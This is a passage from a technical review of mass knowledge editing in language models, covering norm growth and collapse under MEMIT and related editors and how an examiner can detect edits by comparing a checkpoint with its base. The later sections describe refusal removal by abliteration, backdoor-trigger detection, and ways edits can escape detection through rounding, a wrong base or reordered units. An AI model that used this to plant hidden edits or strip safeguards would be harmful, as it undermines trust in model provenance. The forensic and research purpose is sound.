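| 1,000 | 170 | 177 | 181 | 182 | 191 |
| 5,000 | 193 | 183 | 185 | 187 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 212 | 189 | 189 | 192 | 214 |

As the number of edited facts grew from 1,000 to 10,000, the norm rose by 25% in layer 4, 12% in layer 8 and 4% to 7% in the layers between. The model still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the facts. The largest increase was in the first edited layer, not the last, so this editor may not follow the uneven profile expected of ordinary MEMIT.

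This is the best available indication of how one large batch affects the norms, but it is indirect. The editor solved for the five layers separately, whereas MEMIT recomputes the keys after updating each layer. The result also can't be compared with the 199-fold growth in GPT-J to measure the effect of the schedule, because the models differ.

Wang and colleagues tracked the squared norm of the difference matrix, ‖W − W₀‖², over 10,000 edits. The norm stayed lower with RLSEdit than with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Since RLSEdit penalises exactly this quantity, the result doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from solving for all the facts together.

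A direct test would write the same 10,000 facts into copies of one model in a single batch, in 100 batches, and one at a time. It would tune λ separately for each schedule and compare norms only where the edits worked about equally well. Otherwise, a schedule could show less norm growth just because its edits had worked less well.

### The rank of the difference matrix

The rank of the difference matrix doesn't reveal the schedule. The limit for one batch, which is the number of facts N or the matrix's smaller dimension d, whichever is lower, also holds for a sequence, because the rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks:

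rank(W_N − W₀) ≤ min(N, d)

d is 1,600 for GPT2-XL and 4,096 for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. With 100 facts per update, the limit on rank stops rising after 16 updates on GPT2-XL and after 41 on the other two. A difference matrix of rank 4,096 could come from one batch of 5,000 facts, 100 batches of 100 or 10,000 single edits.

Below saturation, the rank of the difference matrix gives the minimum number of facts MEMIT wrote, so a rank of 300 means at least 300 facts. The actual number may be much higher, because facts that share a key together add at most one to the rank. Adding the ranks of different layers would count the same facts more than once, since MEMIT writes each fact into all the edited layers.

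The input directions are also largely the same under both schedules. A standard matrix identity turns the batch update into

Δ = R (I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

so every row of Δ is a combination of the vectors kᵢᵀC₀⁻¹. In a plain sequence, each single-fact update is a column multiplied by one of these same vectors. At the lowest edited layer, the keys themselves are also identical under both schedules, because no edited weights come before them. There, the schedule changes how strongly the update uses each direction and which outputs it produces, but not the space of inputs it can respond to.

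A matrix can also store only a limited number of facts exactly. Each key in GPT2-XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent. With 10,000 facts, at least 3,600 keys are linear combinations of the others, and no matrix can return every target value exactly unless the targets happen to fit the same combinations. Editing in one batch spreads the resulting error over all the facts, while plain sequential editing leaves more of it on the older ones.

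## Does norm growth cause the collapse?

Norm growth probably contributes to collapse, but it can't be the only cause. Limiting the size of the updates delays collapse and sometimes prevents it. But MEMIT fails fairly early even when the length of its target values is fixed, and AlphaEdit can ruin a model whose norms have only about doubled. The answer also depends on what counts as collapse, because edited models fail in several ways that the usual tests don't always distinguish.

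### What counts as collapse

A model has collapsed when it has lost both its edits and its general abilities, such as answering questions and writing coherent text. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that models edited sequentially with ROME and MEMIT collapse in two phases. They slowly forget earlier edits and get worse at other tasks, then fail abruptly. A model can also fail after a single edit, with no slow decline beforehand.

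Liu and colleagues define the collapse point as the first checkpoint at which the model's CounterFact score is 60 or lower. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt, how often it does so on reworded prompts, and how often it still gives the right answer a higher probability than the new object for neighbouring subjects. Because the score mostly measures editing success, unedited Llama-3-8B scores about 12. A model edited with LyapLock, which limits the cumulative damage to old knowledge, scored about 38 after 10,000 edits, although its text was no more repetitive than before editing. A low score can therefore mean that the model has broken or just that the edits did not work.

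After 20,877 single-fact MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the new object on 50.95% of original prompts and 50.95% of reworded ones, and the right answer on 49.05% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. The first and last figures add up to exactly 100%, as we would expect if the model's choice between the two objects no longer depended on the question. If it preferred "baseball" for Michael Jordan, it would also prefer "baseball" for Kobe Bryant, so every success on one measure would be a failure on the other. The results for PRUNE and for RECT, which applies only part of each update, fit this pattern to within 0.01 points.

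### Failure after a single edit

ROME occasionally ruins a model with one edit. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to ROME's code, which uses two different keys for the same subject. One is the average over random prefixes, here k̄. The other, k, comes from the prompt without a prefix. The update that the code computes is

Δ = (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k)

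If the two keys are equal, the denominator is always positive. If they differ, it can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. For example, let C be the identity matrix, k̄ = (1, 0) and k = (0.01, 1). The denominator is 0.01, so the norm of the update is 100 times the length of the residual. If k were used in both places, the norm of the update would be almost equal to the length of the residual.

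In *The Fall of ROME* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In that case k and k̄ differ greatly, because keys from the first position are very different from keys later in a text.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents these failures. The fix mainly changes the scale of the update, since the row vector C⁻¹k̄ keeps its direction and the residual changes only somewhat, so it is good evidence that an update can break a model just by being too large. MEMIT's formula for a single fact divides by 1 + q, where q is never negative, so this fault can't explain its collapse after many edits.

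### The argument for norm growth

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues give the most explicit account of how norm growth could cause collapse, which they call "importance hacking". Their argument has four steps:

1. Repeated edits enlarge a few matrices while the rest of the model stays the same.
2. The outputs of these matrices come to outweigh everything else in the hidden state.
3. Later layers therefore receive inputs unlike those they received in pretraining.
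4. The model can no longer use information from its other modules, so its abilities fail.

The earlier sections covered the evidence for the first step. The second step follows from the architecture if the outputs grow along with the matrices. The hidden state is a sum of module outputs. If one output keeps growing, the sum points more and more in its direction, and normalisation in later modules shrinks the other modules' contributions.

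This could explain why a steady increase in norm leads to sudden failure. Suppose the output of the edited layers is at right angles to the rest of the hidden state. The table gives the size of this remainder after normalisation, relative to a hidden state with no edited output.

| Length of edited output relative to the rest | Remaining size of the ordinary part |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 96% |
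| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 10% |

If the edited output grows exponentially, moving from each row of the table to the next takes about the same number of edits. The model loses almost none of the ordinary signal at first, then most of it within a few steps. A very large output that is similar for every prompt would also explain why a collapsed model's choices no longer depend on the question.

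The direct evidence for the second step is that the edited layers supplied 85% of the summed output lengths in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 MEMIT edits. But the model had probably collapsed long before then, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests with the same model, dataset and batch size, MEMIT had reduced scores on general language tasks to nearly zero by 3,000 edits. The share is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that the edited layers became dominant before the model failed.

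Several experiments support the third step. Liu and colleagues recorded activations at the edited layer for 1,000 factual prompts that were not among the edits. MEMIT's edits moved the average activation away from its original position and spread the activations out, much more after 500 edits than after 100. Xu and colleagues took 2,000 edits made with RECT and compared the final-layer activations for each fact with only that fact's update applied and with all the updates applied. The two sets of activations formed clearly separate groups, so the other edits had changed how the model represented each fact.

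For the fourth step, Liu and colleagues report that editing success falls as the norm rises, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. This is weak evidence of causation because a rank correlation only compares orderings. Anything that rises steadily during the run, including the number of edits, would correlate just as strongly with a steadily falling score.

### Why later activations shrink

Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT2-XL made the hidden state shorter in later layers, although one might expect it to get longer if the edited layers' output outweighs everything else. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model before editing and after 100, 500 and 2,000 edits, and measured the length of the hidden state after each layer. The length stayed the same up to layer 17, the edited layer, then fell in the layers after it, and fell further with more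 edits. At layer 40, the hidden state after 2,000 edits was about half as long as in the original model.

The edited layers' share of the total can grow while the total shrinks if later modules add less than before. Suppose the edited module contributes a vector of length 10 and the later modules contribute 90 in total. If editing doubles the edited module's contribution and halves that of the later modules, the edited module's share rises from 10% to 31%, while the sum falls from 100 to 65. Gupta, Fang and colleagues cite the follow-up paper on importance hacking for this pattern, in which edited layers produce larger outputs and the layers after them produce smaller ones.

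Normalisation is a plausible reason for the later modules' smaller output. These modules learned in pretraining to respond to particular patterns in the hidden state. If the edited layer adds an unfamiliar component, normalisation weakens the familiar patterns, and few later neurons respond to the new component. Each later module then adds less, which leaves the hidden state with a smaller norm for the modules after it, so the deficit grows with depth.

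The GPT2-XL result also casts doubt on the second step of the argument, at least for ROME. The hidden state just after layer 17 didn't get longer. It should have if layer 17's output had outweighed everything before it, unless that output cancelled part of what was already there. This may be because the covariance term in the update puts large weights in input directions that are rare in ordinary text. Later layers can therefore receive unfamiliar inputs even when the edited layer doesn't dominate the hidden state.

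Gupta, Fang and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states had moved to a different region of activation space. For each pair of layers in the unedited model, they trained a logistic regression classifier to tell which of the two layers a hidden state came from. They used 800,000 vectors for training and 200,000 for testing, and accuracy was close to 100% for pairs of different layers. They then tested these classifiers on hidden states from the edited model. Accuracy began to fall right after the edited layer, and after 2,000 edits some classifiers assigned hidden states to the wrong layer.

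They conclude that the hidden states had changed in direction as well as length. The experiment doesn't fully separate these changes, because a logistic regression classifier also responds to length. It computes w·h + b for a hidden state h, and halving h can change the sign of the result when b isn't zero. Since hidden states usually get longer with depth, a shortened hidden state from layer 40 could resemble one from an earlier layer. Scaling all the hidden states to the same length before training the classifier would show how much the directions had changed.

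### Larger updates lead to earlier failure

The best evidence that size matters is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed the order of the edits. They took 4,000 CounterFact facts, computed the norm of MEMIT's update for each one on the unedited Llama-3-8B, and edited the facts in three orders. They repeated the runs with Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), which rescales new values to a fixed length. The table shows the CounterFact score after 300 edits for MEMIT and 1,500 for AlphaEdit.

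| Editor | Default order | Smallest updates first | Largest updates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 85.87 | 84.88 | 51.52 |
| MEMIT with NAS | 90.56 | 90.76 | 90.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 |

Both editors collapsed when the largest updates came first, while the other two orders still worked well. NAS removed this early collapse by changing only the length of the new values, with the same facts in the same order. Overlong values must therefore have been part of the cause, even if the facts with the largest updates might also be harder for some other reason.

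NAS fixes the length of the values, but it didn't entirely remove the effect of order. After 1,000 edits with NAS, MEMIT's score had fallen to 68.59 in this order, compared with 80.32 in the default order.

### Early stopping and norm penalties

ENCORE, the editor that Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues propose, combines the two measures described earlier, early stopping of the value search and a penalty on the norm of the update. The formula becomes

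Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

where λₙ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested each part separately with 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100. Fluency measures how varied the model's word sequences are, and low values mean repetitive text.

| Editor | New object preferred | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
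| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |

The norm penalty saved most of the edits but left the text as repetitive as before. Early stopping greatly improved fluency but raised editing success only modestly. Llama-3-8B needed both to keep its performance on six general tasks through 10,000 edits. On Llama-2-7B, the norm penalty alone did almost as well as the two together. If norm growth were the sole cause of collapse, the norm penalty should have restored fluency along with the edits, provided it kept the norm low.

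The penalty also changes the direction of the update. Suppose the keys vary with a strength of 100 in one input direction and 1 in another. Without the penalty, the inverse magnifies the rare direction 100 times as much as the common one. With λₙ = 10, the factors are 1/11 for the rare direction and 1/110 for the common one, so the ratio drops to 10. The update is smaller, but common directions make up a larger share of it, so ENCORE's results can't be attributed to size alone.

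ENCORE's protection can fail over longer runs. Liu and colleagues used it to make edits one fact at a time from WikiBigEdit, a stream of real changes to Wikidata, and the model collapsed at around 25,000 edits. After 32,541 edits, the model gave the new answer to 4.8% of the questions, compared with 76.8% when NAS was added. A likely reason for the collapse is that ENCORE's penalty applies to each update separately, so thousands of small updates can still add up.

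### Fixing the length of the values

NAS tests the feedback account more directly, because it changes only the length of the new value. Liu and colleagues set that length by running the value search for 1,000 random facts on the unedited model and taking the root-mean-square length of the resulting values. The norm lemma implies that holding later values to this length works against runaway growth.

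They added NAS to MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, and average editing success rose from 51.9% to 89.3%. This average covers all four editors and the three CounterFact percentages, measured at the point where each editor without NAS had just collapsed. A collapsed model gets about 50% on all three, so the choice of moment largely determines the first figure. The delay in collapse is more informative. These are the collapse points for single-fact CounterFact edits:

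| Model | MEMIT | MEMIT with NAS | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 400 | 1,500 | 4,000 | None in 20,877 edits |
| GPT-J | 1,600 | 3,200 | 17,000 | None in 20,877 edits |

NAS delayed MEMIT's collapse by a factor of 3.75 on Llama-3-8B and 2 on GPT-J. The delay didn't come from weaker edits, since MEMIT succeeded on 98.2% of 1,000 separate single edits to Llama-3-8B with or without NAS. The exact length isn't critical, since fixed lengths between 4.6 and 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

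MEMIT with NAS still collapsed, even though NAS suppressed the rapid norm growth. Switching from MEMIT to AlphaEdit made a larger difference, delaying collapse about tenfold on both models. AlphaEdit restricts each update to input directions that ordinary keys hardly use. It also penalises the norm of the update and protects the keys of earlier edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. But it suggests that the length of the values is only one of several factors, and perhaps not the most important.

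UltraEdit (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which isn't a locate-then-edit method, continually normalises the features from which it computes its updates. This is intended to stabilise long runs of edits. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 77.6% of ZsRE questions after 19,086 edits with UltraEdit, compared with less than 1% with MEMIT. On CounterFact, UltraEdit reached only 60.1%, but the text was almost as varied as the unedited model's. Normalisation seems to have kept the model working even where many edits failed. Without comparable norm measurements, we can conclude little from these results about the role of norm growth.

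### The case for damaged directions

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that models collapse mainly because edits disturb the dominant singular directions, which support general abilities. Their main evidence, described in the section on singular values, is that disturbances of equal norm did much more harm in the dominant directions than elsewhere. The harm therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

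Their add-on REVIVE puts this idea into practice. It writes each update in terms of the original matrix's output directions uᵢ and input directions vⱼ:

Δ = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

It then finds the smallest k for which the top k singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is k or less. The edited matrix still maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ for each of these top k components, and no other input direction produces output along their uᵢ, so the edit leaves these components exactly as they were.

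After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the new object was more probable than the original in 95.6% of cases using MEMIT with REVIVE, compared with 62.3% using MEMIT alone. Across the editors tested, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86.34% of their original performance on general language tasks. REVIVE still helped in runs of 20,000 edits.

These results don't show whether the direction or the size of the updates is the main cause of the collapse, because REVIVE also reduces size. Removing components can only make an update smaller, and REVIVE prevented almost all of the norm growth in GPT-J's layer 3 matrix. NAS also affects both, since shorter values produce smaller updates, which usually disturb the dominant directions less.

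REVIVE's rule doesn't limit how large the unprotected components can grow, yet they grew little. Perhaps the filter removed most of each update. Or perhaps the value search has to make longer corrections to get the right answer from a damaged model, so that damage causes some of the norm growth, which in turn causes more damage. Comparing the lengths of the values found early in a run, with and without REVIVE, would help distinguish these explanations.

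Stabilised editors can keep a model working through thousands of edits, but they don't stop new facts from spreading to neighbouring subjects that should have stayed the same. This weakness has little to do with sudden collapse. Unedited Llama-3-8B prefers the right answer for about 90% of neighbouring subjects. This falls to 60.1% with ENCORE, 62.2% with MEMIT plus REVIVE, and 60.4% with AlphaEdit plus NAS, the last after twice as many edits as the others.

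### An editor that keeps the norm fixed

MOSE removes norm growth altogether, because it multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding an update.

To find R, Xu and colleagues put the weight matrix's current outputs for old and new keys into a matrix A, and the desired outputs into a matrix B. R is the rotation or reflection that brings RA as close as possible to B. If the SVD of BAᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. For old facts, the desired outputs are the current ones, so with no new facts, BAᵀ would be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and R could be the identity. New facts move R away from the identity, and a weight λ on the old facts limits how far.

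After 4,000 single-fact CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE, which avoided norm growth, scored 98.9% for editing success, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit and 0% for MEMIT. With 500 updates of ten facts each, MOSE scored 94.2% and AlphaEdit 82.2%. Large numbers of edits therefore don't require the norm to grow.

A constant norm can't fully explain MOSE's advantage, since random rotations would also keep the norm fixed. MOSE works partly because it keeps the outputs for old keys close to their original values. It also chooses which layer to edit for each group of facts, and edits the two neighbouring layers as well. Xu and colleagues found that MOSE performed worst when they made it edit a fixed layer, so the choice of layers also contributes to its advantage.

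### AlphaEdit and PRUNE

PRUNE limits the largest singular values of the accumulated update, but this doesn't cap the norm, because many components can grow up to the limit. If 400 components each had the same strength as the original matrix's largest singular value, their combined norm would be 20 times that value. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, PRUNE's norm grew rapidly, and it collapsed by 400 edits, the same checkpoint as MEMIT. This is evidence that limiting the strongest components isn't enough, but it doesn't count against norm growth as a cause. Adding NAS delayed PRUNE's collapse to 1,500 edits.

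PRUNE's results also vary a lot between research groups. Xu and colleagues report 78.9% editing success after 4,000 single-fact edits, ten times the number at which PRUNE collapsed in Liu and colleagues' tests on the same model and dataset. Liu and colleagues used the version of PRUNE from AlphaEdit's code, so the implementations may differ. The two groups also disagree about AlphaEdit, which has a 90.2% success rate after 4,000 edits in Xu and colleagues' tests but collapses at 4,000 edits in Liu and colleagues' tests. An editor's collapse point is therefore specific to one experiment.

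The collapse under AlphaEdit is harder to explain by norm growth. On Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits in batches of 100 only about doubled the norms, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general abilities had completely collapsed after 8,000. Layer 8 supplied just 7% of the summed output lengths after 10,000 edits, so there is no sign that it outweighed the rest of the model. The second step of the argument by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues therefore doesn't seem to hold here.

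A doubled norm can still reflect a large change, though. If the accumulated update is orthogonal to the original weights, doubling the norm takes an update about 1.7 times as large as the original matrix. By the same calculation, REVIVE's 55% growth on GPT-J corresponds to an update 1.2 times as large as the original, and that model still worked well. The comparison suggests that the update's direction matters more than its size, since AlphaEdit turned the top singular vectors by more than 72 degrees while REVIVE kept them in place. But GPT-J also degrades much less under AlphaEdit than Llama-3-8B does, so part of the difference may come from the model.

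AlphaEdit's protection may also weaken as edits accumulate. It uses the unedited model to work out which input directions ordinary keys use, but each edit in layer 4 changes the keys that reach layers 5 to 8. After thousands of edits, ordinary keys may have moved into directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused. Even a small update in those directions would then disturb the model's output on ordinary text. If this explanation is right, recalculating the protected directions during the run should delay the collapse.

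The damage from an update should depend on how much it changes a layer's outputs on ordinary text, relative to the norm of the hidden state. The weight norm is only a rough measure of this.

Rescaling the matrices would separate the effect of their size from the effect of their direction. In an unedited Llama-3-8B, doubling the five matrices that AlphaEdit changes would give them about the same norms as 10,000 edits do, without changing their singular vectors. If that model still worked, norm growth of this size couldn't explain AlphaEdit's collapse. One could also shrink a collapsed model's edited matrices back to their original norms and check whether any of its abilities return.

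## Comparing a suspect checkpoint with its claimed base

An examiner who has both the suspect checkpoint and the published original can subtract one from the other to see exactly what changed. If the base is the right one, even one different weight proves that the suspect checkpoint isn't the unmodified original. Identifying the kind of change is harder. MEMIT should change a few matrices in consecutive layers, each by a low-rank difference, and may raise their norms. Researchers have measured parts of this pattern in models they edited themselves, but there seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for unknown checkpoints, so using the pattern as forensic evidence relies on inference.

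### The comparison step by step

1. Match the tensors (the stored arrays of weights) by name and shape. Some file formats transpose a matrix or join several attention matrices into one, so this may require conversion.
2. Put both checkpoints in the same number format and list every tensor in which any weight differs.
3. For each changed matrix, compute the norm ratio and the norm of the difference matrix D, the suspect matrix minus the base matrix.
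4. Take the SVD of each difference matrix and count the singular values that are too large to come from rounding.
5. Plot the results against depth, with a separate curve for each type of matrix. An average over a whole layer could hide a change to just one of its matrices.

As an illustration, take an invented 32-layer model with the same layout as Llama-3-8B. Each layer has seven large matrices and two small normalisation vectors, and three more tensors sit outside the layers, which makes 291 in total. Someone has used MEMIT to write 100 facts into it in one batch. The comparison finds 286 identical tensors and five that differ, the second MLP projections of layers 4 to 8. These are the (invented) norms for that type of matrix:

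| Layer | Base norm | Suspect norm | Norm ratio | Norm of D | D relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 1.011 | 12 | 15% |
| 5 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 1.014 | 14 | 17% |
| 6 | 84.0 | 85.7 | 1.020 | 17 | 20% |
| 7 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 1.033 | 22 | 26% |
| 8 | 86.0 | 94.8 | 1.103 | 40 | 47% |
| 9 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

The norm of D is far more sensitive than the norm ratio. If D is orthogonal to the original weights, as in this example, and δ is its norm divided by theirs, the norm ratio is √(1 + δ²), or about 1 + δ²/2 when δ is small. A difference of 15% therefore raises the norm by only 1.1%, and a difference of 1% raises it by 0.005%.

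The SVD finds 100 singular values above the rounding noise in each of the five matrices, which fits a batch of 100 facts. It also gives the directions of the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the top singular vectors of such differences correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. Its method takes the SVD of the difference for every attention-output matrix and every second MLP projection, then flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with any of the top 20 directions of each. On models with a hidden trigger phrase, it flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. These rates are for detecting suspicious inputs to an already fine-tuned model, so they don't measure how often the method would detect an edited checkpoint.

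### The noise floor of 16-bit storage

Most open models store each weight in 16 bits, often as bfloat16 (bf16), which keeps only 8 significant bits. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the gap between a weight and the next value bf16 can represent is therefore about 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's size. The effect on the comparison depends on the base's format.

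If the base has 32-bit weights and the suspect has bf16 weights, nearly every weight differs slightly even when nobody edited anything. The rounding errors give a difference matrix whose norm is about 0.15% of the original matrix's norm. Rounding the base to bf16 removes this noise completely from the unedited matrices, so the examiner should do this before listing changes.

If the base is already in bf16, rounding can erase part of the edit. A change smaller than half the gap to the next bf16 number rounds back to the original weight, so an edit that altered every weight by 0.1% would vanish and have no effect on the model's answers. A partly erased edit could still work, but its difference matrix would be smaller and would no longer have exactly the rank that MEMIT's formula implies.

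Rounding errors generally have full rank, so the exact rank of D is of little use to the examiner, and the rank limits from the section on batches apply only to the components that stand out from the noise. Low-rank edits stand out well. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the largest singular value of the noise in a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix is only about 2.4% of the noise's norm. For a 32-bit base matrix of norm 80, the noise would have a norm of 0.12 and a largest singular value of about 0.003. A single-fact edit of norm 0.05 would hardly change the norm of D, but its one component would be about 17 times as strong as the strongest component of the noise.

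Coarser formats add more rounding noise. In a simple 4-bit scheme with one scale for every 64 weights, the rounding error has a norm roughly a tenth of the matrix's. In the example, this would add noise with a norm of 8 and a largest singular value of about 0.2 to every matrix. The layer 4 edit would still be visible, because its 100 components have a combined norm of 12, or about 1.2 each if they are equally strong.

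### What other changes look like

Fine-tuning usually alters matrices throughout the model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models with their bases and counted the weights that were identical in bf16. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged and barely altered the singular values. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these sparse changes are spread about equally over all layers and have nearly full rank. A large share of unchanged weights is therefore normal after reinforcement learning, but long runs of completely unchanged layers are unusual.

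LoRA is harder to distinguish from MEMIT because it also makes low-rank changes. According to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), fine-tuning with LoRA of rank r changes each layer by a matrix of rank r or less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds new singular vectors among a matrix's strongest, so a new top singular vector is not specific to editing. People usually apply LoRA to all layers, but someone could apply it at rank 16 to just the second MLP projections of layers 4 to 8, and the result would match a MEMIT batch of 16 facts in location and rank.

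MEMIT's formula suggests a way to distinguish its edits from LoRA updates. Every row of a MEMIT update is a combination of the vectors kᵢᵀC₀⁻¹, where the kᵢ are the keys of the edited subjects, so multiplying D by C₀ leaves combinations of the keys themselves. An examiner could estimate C₀ from Wikipedia text, as MEMIT does, and check whether the keys of real names lie in the space spanned by the rows of DC₀. In the lowest edited layer, an edited subject's key should lie almost entirely in that space. A random vector with 14,336 entries would have only about 0.7% of its squared length in a 100-dimensional space, though the keys of unedited names would have more because real keys share some common directions. There is no reason to expect this pattern from LoRA. The test requires a list of candidate names, and nobody seems to have tried it.

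Abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, also changes second MLP projections. The standard method finds a unit output direction r associated with refusal and removes it from the matrices that write to the hidden state. W becomes W − rrᵀW, so the difference has rank one and the squared norm falls by ‖rᵀW‖². Abliteration typically changes many layers and includes the attention output matrices, while MEMIT edits only the MLP matrices in a short block of layers and usually raises their norms.

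The table compares these changes. (M) marks what researchers have measured on at least some models, and (F) what follows from the method.

| Change | Where weights differ | Norms over depth | Difference matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised full fine-tuning | Nearly everywhere (M) | Rise in all layers (M, Llama-2-7B) | Usually full rank (F) |
| Reinforcement learning | All layers, but many weights unchanged (M) | Almost constant (M) | Nearly full rank (M) |
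| LoRA, added into the weights | Chosen matrices, usually in all layers (F) | Rise in all layers (M, Llama-2-7B) | Rank r or less (F) |
| Averaging with another model | Wherever either model differs from the base (F) | Depend on both models (F) | Weighted sum of both differences (F) |
| Quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits) | All quantised matrices (F) | Almost constant (F) | Noise without strong components (F) |
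| Refusal removal | Attention outputs and second MLP projections in many layers (F) | Fall slightly (F) | Close to rank one (M) |
| Fine-tuning a few layers | Those layers, usually all their matrices (F) | Rise in those layers (M) | Usually full rank (F) |
| MEMIT | Second MLP projections in a short block of layers (F) | Rise in that block only (M) | Rank no higher than the number of facts (F) |

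A real checkpoint can combine changes from several rows of the table. Averaging an edited copy equally with its base halves the differences but keeps their rank and directions. The table's "full rank" entries also don't show how evenly a change is spread. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports that the top component's share of the squared norm stayed high in six fully fine-tuned Qwen models, so ordinary training can also produce concentrated differences.

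### What norm growth adds

If the exact base is available, norm growth adds little to the proof that someone changed the model. The location and rank of the weight differences are also better evidence of the method. Norm growth still roughly indicates how extensive the editing was, since a tenfold increase in five matrices suggests far more than a few corrected facts.

Norms matter more when the examiner doesn't have the exact base. Publishers often release several versions of a model, and a copy made from the instruction-tuned version will differ from the pretrained version in every matrix. The examiner can then look for second MLP projections with norm ratios well above those of their neighbours. If 27 of the 32 ratios lie between 0.99 and 1.02 and the other five are around 10, those five layers stand out despite the wrong base. The 100-fact edit in the example would be much harder to see,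 because its ratios fall within that range in layers 4 and 5, are only slightly higher in layers 6 and 7, and clearly stand out only in layer 8, at 1.10.

The difference matrices can also remain informative when the base is wrong. Hurtado compared a Qwen3 model edited to remove refusals with the pretrained version rather than its true base, the instruction-tuned version. The average share of the squared norm in each difference matrix's top component fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit. That edit had one strong component per matrix, while MEMIT may spread its changes over hundreds of weaker ones, so a wrong base could hide more of a MEMIT edit.

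Examiners can also search for the right base. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* found that the distance between two models' weights is a good indicator of whether one was fine-tuned from the other. In a heavily edited copy, a few enlarged matrices could dominate the total distance. Examiners could reduce this risk by computing the distance for each matrix separately and choosing the base with the smallest median.

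Norms also stay the same under some changes that make direct subtraction useless. For example, reordering an MLP's hidden units, along with the matching rows and columns of its two projection matrices, doesn't change the model's output. Nearly every weight in those matrices will differ from the base, but their norms and singular values will not change. If all the matrices differ but their norms agree to several decimal places, the examiner should check for reordering before concluding that someone retrained the model.

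### Can norm ratios reveal the number of edits?

The norm ratio between a suspect checkpoint and its claimed base can't establish how many facts were edited without much more information. How the norm grows with the number of edits is uncertain, and the choice of editor matters even more. After 10,000 edits, the same GPT-J matrix had a norm ratio of 199 under plain MEMIT but only 1.55 with REVIVE.

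Even when the model and editor are known, it is hard to estimate the number of edits from the norm. With REVIVE, that matrix's norm rose only about 6% between 2,000 and 10,000 facts, so a small variation between runs could change the estimate by thousands of edits.

In other kinds of training, more data can go with smaller weight changes. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) analysed 210 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, each fine-tuned on one to six images, and found that the norm of the LoRA update fell as the number of images grew. The datasets were small and the training method was different, so the result doesn't predict how MEMIT behaves, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger norm always means more data.

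The number of components above the noise is a better guide, since it gives a minimum number of edited facts if the editor was MEMIT. The examiner could also run the suspected editor on the base with different numbers of facts, batch sizes and values of λ, and see which runs produce similar norms and spectra. This would give a range for the number of facts, though the range would depend on the settings tried.

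### Collapse as evidence

A model that produces repetitive nonsense might have received too many edits, but a failed merge, an excessive learning rate, careless quantisation or a damaged file could also be the cause. People who distribute edited models will usually test them first and discard those that no longer work, so collapse is probably much rarer among released edited models than in experiments that keep editing until the model fails.

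A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 2% of the copies on a model hub contain mass edits. Suppose also that 40% of all mass-edited models collapse, and that their makers discard nine in ten of the collapsed ones and release all the others. Out of every 100 mass-edited models, they release 4 collapsed and 60 working ones, so 6.25% of the released mass-edited models are broken. Finally, suppose 2% of the other copies on the hub are broken for unrelated reasons.

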